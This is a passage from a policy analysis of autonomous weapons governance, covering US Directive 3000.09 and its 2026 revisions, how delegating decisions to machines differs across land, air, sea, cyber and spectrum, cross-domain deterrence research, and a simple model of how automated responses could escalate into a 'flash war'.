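Outsiders have almost no evidence of how strict the process is. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When Human Rights Watch asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop asked the department similar questions over several months that year, and the Pentagon stayed quiet about its reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made a vague procedure usable by adding a flowchart and an advisory working group, but set no major new limits on what the department could develop.

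### The duties of a theatre commander

Under the directive, theatre commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval, and must follow the rules of engagement. They must include autonomous weapons in their mission plans where appropriate, and report needs that such weapons might meet. They must also ensure that, without senior approval, nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

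This last duty does limit the theatre's authority somewhat. Suppose the department exempted the boat's gun from review because the gun would only defend the boat against drones, under supervision. If the theatre staff now wants to send the boat to hunt small craft, it first needs approval from Washington. A weapon that has already passed the review needs a new one if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

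A commander cannot treat a software update as routine maintenance if it changes what the weapon may attack. Reviewers check whether the weapon will still work as its users intend, but they do not have to consider whether a rival would see the new use as crossing an escalation threshold.

### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an artificial intelligence strategy that required companies to accept "any lawful use" of the models they sell to his department. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) interprets the strategy as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The policy soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon used on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons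 and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military use. For a commander, the January order removed a possible outside limit but did not cancel Directive 3000.09. Five months later, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published with Horowitz, that the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits.

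In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The department did not publish it, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

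This is a forecast about future forces, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it permits commanders to deploy such a system today. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is the department's description of current practice, but Directive 3000.09 permits more, and the statement does not specify which decisions are critical. If AI-initiated action becomes normal, the person monitoring it will be on the loop and will need enough time and information to stop a mistake.

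On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the secretary of war to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum holds commanders accountable for meeting its legal and civil-liberties obligations at every level of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, but leaves the department to decide how quickly a commander must be able to act and through which link. It also prohibits any company from being able to disable or materially modify a system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

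The 90 days ended on 3 September. In early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest published version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued something it has not released. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy may never become public.

Horowitz, who had by then left the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He thought an update made sense given the pace of technology, but noted that everything depended on its substance. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Democrats in Congress feared that the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input.

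### The Senate's draft rules

Some members of Congress want to put the main requirements into law, where a secretary could not change them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system would have to have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and, in a separate clause, keep AI out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

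These rules would help most after something had gone wrong. If the patrol boat fired on a fishing vessel, a theatre commander could learn from the boat's records within hours whether it had misread a radar return or followed an approved rule, and could then explain this to the other government. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that a commander in Europe could learn from a boat that nearly fired in the Gulf. However, according to the Arms Control Association, the administration had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected.

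The draft does not settle what supervision means after a link has failed, when a boat may have a working stop button that no operator can reach. In early October it was still unclear whether the final bill would include the committee's plan for a new robotics command, which was only in the Senate's version. At the end of November, Hegseth's staff were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass the legislation they wanted for a similar command.

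### Who would write doctrine, and who would command?

Hegseth proposed his version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt, under Owen West and Max Strasiser, has one year to build it. On 30 November they issued a one-page memo, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating.

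Reports differ on whether the Pentagon needs Congress to create the command. Vincent reported that a new command of this kind requires statutory authorisation. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress, though the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. The second account fits the precedent of US Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. Under the November memo, the secretary could delegate his existing powers if the legislation fails in Congress.

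The published plans deal mostly with buying, building and sustaining uncrewed systems, but they suggest that the theatre commander would still command those systems in combat. West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that theatre commanders "must be able to wield them in combat" and that each theatre should build its own mix. US Special Operations Command, whose budget powers Hegseth took as a model, works in much the same way. It trains and equips special forces, but by law the theatre commander commands their missions unless the president or the secretary directs otherwise.

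Responsibility for doctrine is less clear. Directive 3000.09 tasks the chairman of the Joint Chiefs with writing joint doctrine for autonomous weapons, while the services write doctrine for their own forces. The Senate committee's proposed command would also develop doctrine, but the mission statement in the November memo does not mention doctrine. Three or more headquarters might therefore shape how the patrol boat behaves before it reaches the theatre commander, who would be responsible for the consequences.

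A new command's incentives could matter as much as its formal powers. West and Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the department buys in large numbers. Unless the judges scored restraint, a boat would gain little from correctly holding its fire near a confused fishing crew. Theatre staffs could ask for restraint to be scored now, while Project Agincourt is still designing its tests.

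### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a policy statement of June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising a system in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A British captain who programs an automatic defensive system in advance could therefore meet the requirement in much the same way as an American one, although Britain's published position sounds stricter. The ministry also declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

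NATO has agreed on principles for the use of AI rather than detailed rules for autonomous weapons. The strategy members adopted in 2021 calls for systems that are lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and for efforts to reduce bias. Under the principle of governability, people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. Each member still reviews its own weapons, so two similar boats in one task group could have different approved automatic modes.

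China has set out its position mainly in the United Nations talks in Geneva, where states agreed in September 2026 on basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable types. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expected of it. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all these conditions. A Chinese boat that chose its own targets might not count as unacceptable if it had a working stop command.

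China also has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. An American staff cannot tell from the Geneva paper who must approve such a boat or whether it would fire after losing its link.

### Where limits on escalation would have to come from

Suppose the patrol boat has passed every American review. Its gun works, its operators know its weaknesses and it stays within two miles of the buoy. One night it correctly identifies an approaching craft as a rival coastguard vessel, correctly applies the captain's test for hostile intent and destroys it. Nobody has fired in the strait for months, and the rival's government sees the sinking as the first act of a war.

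Under Directive 3000.09, this is not a failure, because the directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and the boat hit what they had told it to hit. The directive's testing, training and controls therefore protect against accidental escalation but offer very little protection against inadvertent escalation. The British and NATO principles and the Senate draft also concentrate on preventing accidents. The directive's limits on time and area come closest to limiting escalation, but they are not tied to borders or particular rivals and do not distinguish a first shot from a later one.

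On 28 September Hegseth ordered the department to shorten the approval of defences against drones and set a target of days or weeks for connecting tested systems to military networks. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The order does not change the existing rules on operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. New equipment could therefore reach a base well before the theatre staff has considered what its automatic mode might do near a border or set rules for using it.

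The theatre commander can close some of this gap with existing powers, by adding restrictions to the rules of engagement. Those restrictions can also influence design, because Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to confirm, before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, that people can use it in accordance with the rules of engagement that apply or are reasonably likely to apply. If the commander has already ruled that no uncrewed boat may fire across a certain line or at a coastguard vessel without a named officer's permission, engineers can build and test the boats to comply. Boats delivered before the rule is written may have software that cannot apply it.

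## How does delegation to machines differ between land, air, sea, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum?

A theatre commander who limits what an uncrewed boat may do near a rival's coastguard cannot simply apply the same rule to a drone, a ground robot or software. Speed is the main argument for letting a machine respond, and the time available ranges from a fraction of a second to several months, depending on the setting. The consequences of a wrong response also vary, depending on how many civilians and neutrals are nearby, how confidently a force can identify its attacker, and whether the effect is reversible, stays where its user intended and is visible to the other side.

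### Land

Civilians are harder to avoid on land than anywhere else. They live among the fighters, may wear similar clothes, and pass behind walls and trees that block sensors. A weapon that fires in error there is likely to kill someone. But ground forces are slow and their movements are hard to hide, so a commander may have hours to respond to an advancing column, though only seconds to respond to shells and small attack drones.

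It can be hard to tell why someone has crossed a boundary, even when the boundary is clear. On 9 June 2024 about 20 North Korean soldiers, carrying work tools and a few weapons, crossed the line dividing the two Koreas. South Korean troops broadcast warnings and fired warning shots, and the soldiers went back. The South's military concluded that they had probably lost their way in thick undergrowth. In the 2000s South Korea had tested an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, for use along the same border, and accounts differ on whether it could fire without a person's approval. The robot's sensors could have shown an operator that the soldiers had crossed the line, but would have given much less information about why.

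Replacing troops with machines may also weaken a political signal. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, judged land forces better than forces in other domains at making threats believable. An opponent can see a large army and knows that it cannot leave quickly and that its government is paying a lot to keep it there. American troops in Cold War Europe might not have stopped a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have committed Washington to a larger war. A line of ground robots could delay the same attack without creating the same commitment. Because a government could absorb the loss of robots more easily in a crisis, an enemy might be more willing to attack them.

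### Air

Aircraft and missiles leave only minutes or seconds for a decision. There are fewer bystanders in the air than on land, and airliners mostly follow known routes and transmit their identity. Radar can track a large aircraft over long distances, so each side usually knows whose it is, though it may be much harder to establish who owns a small drone. Governments still dispute where an aircraft was and what it did.

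On 20 June 2019 an Iranian surface-to-air missile destroyed an American RQ-4, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. RFE/RL reported that US Central Command said the drone was in international airspace, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump ordered strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries. A senior official quoted by The Iran Primer said aircraft were already flying when they were ordered to stand down. Trump said a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he considered "not proportionate" to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

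The United States instead announced new sanctions, and American officials told reporters that Cyber Command had attacked Iranian military computers. Iran displayed the wreckage. A commander in its Revolutionary Guards said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to.

Four years later, on 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. By the American account, they dumped fuel on the drone and one of them struck its propeller, and its remote operators then brought it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and blamed a sharp manoeuvre by the drone. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador and released video from the drone's camera. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the interception, and Russia's minister nominated the pilots for state awards. Officials said American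 surveillance flights continued, for a time farther from Crimea.

In both cases nobody had died, and political leaders had hours or days to choose a response. An automatic self-defence mode could have removed that opportunity. If an armed MQ-9 had been programmed to fire on any fighter that came within 50 metres, the encounter might have killed a Russian pilot instead of breaking a propeller. However, if the Iranian commander's account is true, Iran attacked the RQ-4 partly because destroying it seemed less dangerous than killing Americans, so a force that sends drones may face more attacks, each less serious.

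### Sea

At sea, the time available for a decision depends on what is approaching. A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. A speedboat doing 40 knots takes about four minutes to cover the last 5 kilometres, which leaves time for a radio call and a warning shot. A captain who sets one automatic mode for both threats needlessly gives up those four minutes.

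Neutral vessels are common where navies are most likely to meet. A merchant ship may have a Greek owner, a Panamanian flag and a Filipino crew, so one mistaken attack can anger several governments outside the dispute. Crews can often identify a surface vessel by sight, but identification is much less certain underwater, where the other side may not know that a craft is there.

Force at sea can also take a useful intermediate form, in which one side seizes a vessel and later returns it. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* reports that the Chinese crew launched a small boat and picked up the drone while the American survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. The drone had just finished a pre-programmed survey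 route, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016).

Washington called the seizure unlawful and demanded the drone back through government channels. China said its sailors had found an unidentified object and examined it to protect shipping. China returned the drone on 19 December. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman credited "quite smooth communication channels" between the two militaries, according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*.

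This outcome depended on the restraint of the *Bowditch*'s crew and on the drone's inability to resist. Two governments can spend days negotiating over a captured machine only if nobody has fired. A drone programmed to treat seizure as an attack, or to destroy itself when handled, could have injured the Chinese sailors in the small boat. American forces said that an attempt to seize a Saildrone in September 2026 ended with two boats destroyed.

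### Cyberspace

In cyberspace, security software can block a connection in milliseconds, but an intruder may stay inside a network for months before anyone notices. Private companies own most of the networks involved, so almost any operation passes through civilian property.

The defender may also struggle to tell what an intrusion is for. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that the same intrusion could be espionage, a coercive signal, preparation for a later attack or part of an imminent one. A network defender has nobody to ask, whereas a ship's captain can radio an approaching boat to find out what it wants. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* names spying mistaken for an attack as one way a cyber operation could alarm a nuclear power.

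NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, shows how a cyberattack can spread beyond the country where it is released. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then copied itself from machine to machine without further orders. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the United States added sanctions in March. Russia denied responsibility.

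In effect, NotPetya's makers delegated the choice of victims to a program. Defensive automation can be much safer if it acts only on its owner's network. Software that cuts off an infected computer may disrupt work, but an administrator can reconnect the machine, and a rival government has no reason to object. Software that strikes back at the apparent source is far riskier, because attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the return strike could disable a hospital server in a neutral country.

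### The electromagnetic spectrum

Machines have made decisions in the electromagnetic spectrum for decades with little public argument. An aircraft's defensive equipment can detect a missile's radar and start jamming it in a fraction of a second, before the pilot could identify the signal. Jamming also seems mild because it ends when the jammer stops transmitting.

Jamming can affect civilians because radio waves travel beyond the battlefield and civilians may depend on the same frequencies. Receivers in several places can together locate a strong transmitter if it transmits for long enough, but they are less useful for identifying who ordered the jamming and who the target was. The crew or machine being jammed may not even detect the attack, since a fault can also cause a lost signal.

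This ambiguity has persisted even after very public incidents. Outsiders still cannot tell whether an electronic attack or an equipment failure caused the United States to lose an RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that Iran obtained almost intact in December 2011. Iranian engineers claimed to have cut its links and fed it false positions until it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

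| Feature | Land | Air | Sea | Cyberspace | Electromagnetic spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Hours for a ground advance; seconds for shells and small drones | Seconds to minutes | Minutes or more for vessels; seconds to minutes for missiles | Milliseconds to block a connection; months to find some intrusions | Fractions of a second to minutes |
| Civilians and neutrals | Many, close to the fighters | Fewer; airliners usually identify themselves | Many merchant and fishing vessels near coasts and straits | Nearly everywhere, since companies own most networks | Many users share the frequencies |
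| Identifying the attacker | Often good; poor for unmarked troops and small drones | Good for large aircraft; poor for small drones | Good on the surface; poor under water | Slow and often uncertain | Location possible; owner and purpose less clear |
| Reversing the effect | Rarely | Not after a shoot-down | Possible after a seizure, not after a sinking | Often possible from backups, with exceptions | Jamming stops at once; its consequences may not |
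| Staying where intended | Mostly | Mostly; debris and stray missiles can cross borders | Mostly; mines can drift | Poor for software that spreads by itself | Poor for powerful jamming |
| Visible to the other side | Usually | Usually | Usually on the surface, seldom below it | Often hidden | Noticeable as a lost signal, easily taken for a fault |

The table suggests that a short response time alone is a poor guide to delegation. Missile defence at sea and counterattacks in cyberspace both happen faster than a person can deliberate. But a missile is easy to recognise and the ship's response usually stays over open water, whereas an automated cyber counterattack may hit the wrong target in a country uninvolved in the conflict.

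### How an act in one domain forces a decision in another

Jamming most directly connects the electromagnetic spectrum to delegation, because it can cut a drone off from its operator. In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If an operator's transmitter is 100 kilometres from a drone and an enemy jammer of equal power, with a similar antenna, is 10 kilometres from it, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the operator's commands. Directional antennas and signals that hop between frequencies reduce this advantage but do not always remove it.

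The jammer may block the operator's commands to the drone but not the drone's video, which travels to a receiver at the operator's base, far from the jammer. The operator could then watch the drone approach a ship and be unable to stop it. The drone follows its lost-link instructions, which someone wrote in advance without knowing the circumstances. The officer who ordered the jamming may have meant to prevent an attack without bloodshed, but the jamming keeps the only person who could have called off the attack from doing so.

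False position data can have a similar result without loss of contact. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Dutch and Polish fighters shot some of them down. Belarus said it had warned Poland about the drones and that electronic warfare had sent them off course. Russia denied having planned to hit targets in Poland. The Polish government rejected the idea of an accident, asked its NATO allies for formal consultations, and temporarily closed several airports. Two days after the shoot-downs, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen its air defences in the region.

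Everyone knew the drones were Russian, so attribution was hardly a problem. The governments disagreed about intent, which the wreckage could not establish. If jamming sent even some of the drones off course, as Belarus said, then Ukraine's electronic defence contributed to the first known time NATO aircraft fired on Russian drones over allied territory. If Russia sent them deliberately, as Poland said, it could still blame jamming, and that would be hard to disprove.

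Jamming also changes what armed forces buy. In Ukraine, both armies responded to it with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with software that steers a drone onto its target for the last part of the flight. The cable keeps a person in control, but it limits range and can snag. The software continues the attack after the radio link fails. Repeated jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to delegate the final approach to machines in advance.

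A cyber intrusion can cause a physical attack indirectly, by corrupting the data that an automated weapon acts on. For example, a destroyer in automatic mode might have orders to engage any fast, low object that approaches from the north without a friendly signal. An intruder who reaches the ship's data network could insert a false track that meets those conditions, and the ship would fire a missile at a target that doesn't exist. Worse, the intruder could delete a real aircraft's friendly signal, and the ship would shoot the aircraft down while following its captain's rules. The aircraft's government could identify the ship that fired, but the intruder might remain hidden for months.

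There is no confirmed public case of an attack caused this way, and warships compare data from several sensors, which makes the deception harder. In June 2021 someone carried out a cruder version with public data, making ship-tracking websites show the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. The false tracks came from a system in which ships broadcast their own positions, so they would not have fooled a naval radar, but they could well have misled software that collects public data for a headquarters.

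In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson describes how such a headquarters might behave. In her scenario, software near a contested strait combines satellite images, radar returns and radio emissions into an alert that a rival may be preparing to launch missiles. Leaders receive recommended responses within minutes, while the other side's identity and purpose are still uncertain. Watson also lists creating false sensor inputs as a use of cyber and electronic attack. If the alert came from such an input, a person could approve every step and still order a response to an event that never happened.

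### The dispute over cross-domain response

People face a related difficulty when they choose a response in a different domain from the original act. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines cross-domain deterrence as using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another, such as threatening to answer a cyberattack with sanctions or a military strike. The practice is ancient, and Britain long relied on its navy to discourage invasion by stronger continental armies. American officials gave it a name near the end of the George W. Bush administration, when they began to worry about attacks on satellites and networks, according to *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019).

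In 2010 the Pentagon gathered scholars and industry experts to examine the subject. Lindsay and Gartzke recount that the group worried most about uncertainty. States had little shared experience of what counted as a proportionate response to a new kind of attack, so a step that one side meant as de-escalation might provoke the other to strike first. The group also asked how a government could deter attacks it could not trace, since a threat works only if the attacker expects to be identified.

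In Lindsay and Gartzke's view, complexity is partly a sign that deterrence works, because a rival deterred from attacking in one domain looks for an alternative in another. They also thought that a state could gain from complexity by handling it better than its opponent. Their later comparison of domains adds a reason for caution about cyber threats. A cyber weapon depends on secrecy, so a government that reveals it to make a threat believable helps the target fix the vulnerability it exploits.

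Much of the disagreement depends on whether people judge an attack by its effects alone or also by its means. If only effects matter, a commander can answer a cyberattack that destroys a power station with a missile that destroys a similar one, and expect both sides to regard the exchange as even. If means matter too, the missile crosses a threshold that the cyberattack did not. *The Role of Effects, Saliencies and Norms in U.S. Cyberwar Doctrine* (Farrell and Glaser, 2017) considers how people could still perceive the two kinds of attack differently when their effects are identical.

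Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested the point on the American public. They published the full study in 2019 and described an early version for Good Authority, a political science site. Almost 1,100 US citizens, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, each read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers varied the means of attack (cyber, air or nuclear) and the severity of the financial losses, casualties or fallout, then asked what retaliation respondents would support.

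In scenarios where an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. The number of deaths was comparable, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks suggests that the means of attack affected people's judgement. Kreps and Schneider suggested that respondents may have found a deadly cyberattack hard to imagine, doubted that anyone could identify the attacker, or felt less fear without bombs and explosions.

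The result supports a threshold between cyber and physical attack, though not a firm one. Two in five respondents still wanted airstrikes after the cyberattack. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, and the researchers divided the sample among several scenarios, so each percentage is based on only part of it. Respondents also had no responsibility for the consequences. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of covert attacks and retaliation, says it is unclear why the public reacts less strongly to cyberattacks, and notes that other researchers have found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism.

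Other evidence gives more weight to an attack's effects. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, asked Americans about cyberattacks whose features varied independently and found support for retaliation in kind. Support for harsher responses grew with the harm, though not in a straight line. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), respondents thought that billions of dollars of damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The attacker's reason and the type of target mattered less. These findings are compatible with the Kreps and Schneider result, since people can care about the damage and still prefer to answer a cyberattack with another one.

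Booth and Reddie studied deterrence from the attacker's side with an online wargame called Tantalus. Players chose an action, received any threats from other players, and could then change their minds before the action took effect. This let the researchers observe attacks that threats had prevented, which historical records seldom include. Across 394 games and 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack, but players issued them much less often when they faced a possible cyber operation. Booth and Reddie think defenders may be missing chances to deter cyber operations, though they acknowledge that a game may not predict how real leaders behave.

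Analysts also disagree about whether cyber operations widen conflicts at all. Schneider, quoted by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*, described an "emerging consensus" that they are not unusually escalatory. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) sets out the pessimists' reply that cyber aggression had ratcheted up over two decades, from the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme to NotPetya. The paper itself argues that the answer depends on the situation, and that capabilities which relieve pressure in calmer times may increase it in an acute crisis. Most of the evidence that cyber operations are not unusually escalatory comes from calmer times.

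The American response to the loss of the RQ-4 in 2019 fits the more hopeful view. Trump replaced a planned missile strike with sanctions and, by officials' accounts, a cyber operation, and Iran did not respond with a larger attack. But people made that choice after weighing the likely deaths. An automatic rule that matched damage to damage would have had to specify what damage was equivalent to losing an uncrewed aircraft worth more than 100 million dollars. Leal and Musgrave's respondents equated very large financial losses with deaths, while Trump would not accept 150 likely deaths in return for an uncrewed aircraft, so a programmer could not have relied on either alone to write the rule. The surveys are even weaker evidence of how leaders in Beijing, Moscow or Tehran would judge a missile strike launched in response to a cyberattack.

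## How could automated responses escalate a clash faster than people can stop it?

An automatic rule for answering attacks becomes more dangerous when the opponent has one too, because each system's response can set off the other's and the exchange can grow for as long as both keep running. Writers on military technology call the extreme case a "flash war", a conflict that begins or widens within seconds or minutes because automated systems react to each other before people can stop them. There is no known example of one, so the concern is based on reasoning, a comparison with financial markets and simple arithmetic.

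Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, did much to popularise the idea. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that stock exchanges can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he asked whether machines could interact so fast that a fight escalates in ways people struggle to control.

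In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagined a severe crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The control software would have a split second to react to any sign of attack, either by evading or by firing before the enemy could destroy the swarm. A sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or sun glint that the software mistakes for a rocket flame could start the shooting. Altmann and Sauer both belong to a committee that campaigns for arms control on military robots.

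Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* analyses two properties of autonomous weapons: greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices. A flash war, in which automated responses escalate a clash faster than people can stop it, requires both properties on both sides, but they don't always occur together. A ship's automatic gun is extremely fast but works within settings the captain chose that day, while an underwater drone on a month-long patrol may be slow and out of contact the whole time.

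### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual model for a flash war is the "flash crash" on Wall Street. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in several minutes and then quickly rebounded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, spent almost five months reconstructing the events for their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

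By their account, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, and this batch was worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a selling program that aimed for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts at first. They seldom hold large positions for long, and they were soon trading contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, and a program that follows volume sells faster when volume rises, even if the price is collapsing. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

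At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied once trading resumed. Duffy (2010), the exchange's chairman, told the Senate that the contract gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes. The disruption had meanwhile spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

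The crash did not depend on any fast trader's software going wrong. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini transaction from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

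That finding qualifies the claim in *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that high-frequency algorithms were the primary drivers of the crash. A person's decision to sell without a price limit arguably mattered as much. The military equivalent might be an order for a group of armed boats to answer every attack at a fixed rate, with no limit on area, duration or total force. Each boat could perform exactly as it had in testing while the group did something nobody wanted. The essay also notes that investors who sold in alarm deepened the fall, so a person who steps in will not necessarily calm a clash.

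### A simple model of action and reaction

How fast a clash grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Call the size of a response divided by the size of the attack the response factor, *k*. A side that fires 12 missiles in answer to 10 has a *k* of 1.2. In one full exchange, side B answers side A's attack and A then answers B's, which multiplies the force by both factors in turn. An attack of size *F* therefore becomes, after *n* full exchanges,

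*F* × (*k*<sub>A</sub> × *k*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the product of the two factors is above 1, the fighting grows. If it is below 1, the fighting dies away.

Suppose each side has a *k* of 1.2, a full exchange takes 30 seconds, and ten minutes pass before a human intervenes. Each exchange multiplies the force used by 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2), so after 20 exchanges a fight that began with one missile would require salvoes of about 1,470. If each side's *k* is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.81, and after 20 exchanges the force shrinks to about 1.5 per cent of the original.

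| Response factors | Product | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | × 4.3 | × 38 | × 1,470 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 | × 2.1 | × 6.7 | × 45 |
| 1.5 and 0.6 | 0.90 | × 0.66 | × 0.35 | × 0.12 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | × 0.43 | × 0.12 | × 0.015 |

Intervening after two minutes instead of ten matters a great deal when the product is above 1, and very little when it is below. Lowering both factors from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the ten-minute result from 1,470 to 45, and no staff could estimate its own forces' behaviour that precisely, let alone the enemy's. One side's restraint can also offset the other's aggression. In the third row, one side answers every attack with 50 per cent more force, but the fight still fades because the other answers with only 60 per cent as much. Caps on automatic responses work by lowering a side's factor.

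Restraint by one side does not always stop two automated systems from escalating. On Amazon's marketplace in 2011, one bookseller's program priced an out-of-print biology textbook just below a rival's copy, while the rival's program set its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27. According to Altmann and Sauer, the price reached $23.7 million within weeks, without a sale, before one of the sellers intervened.

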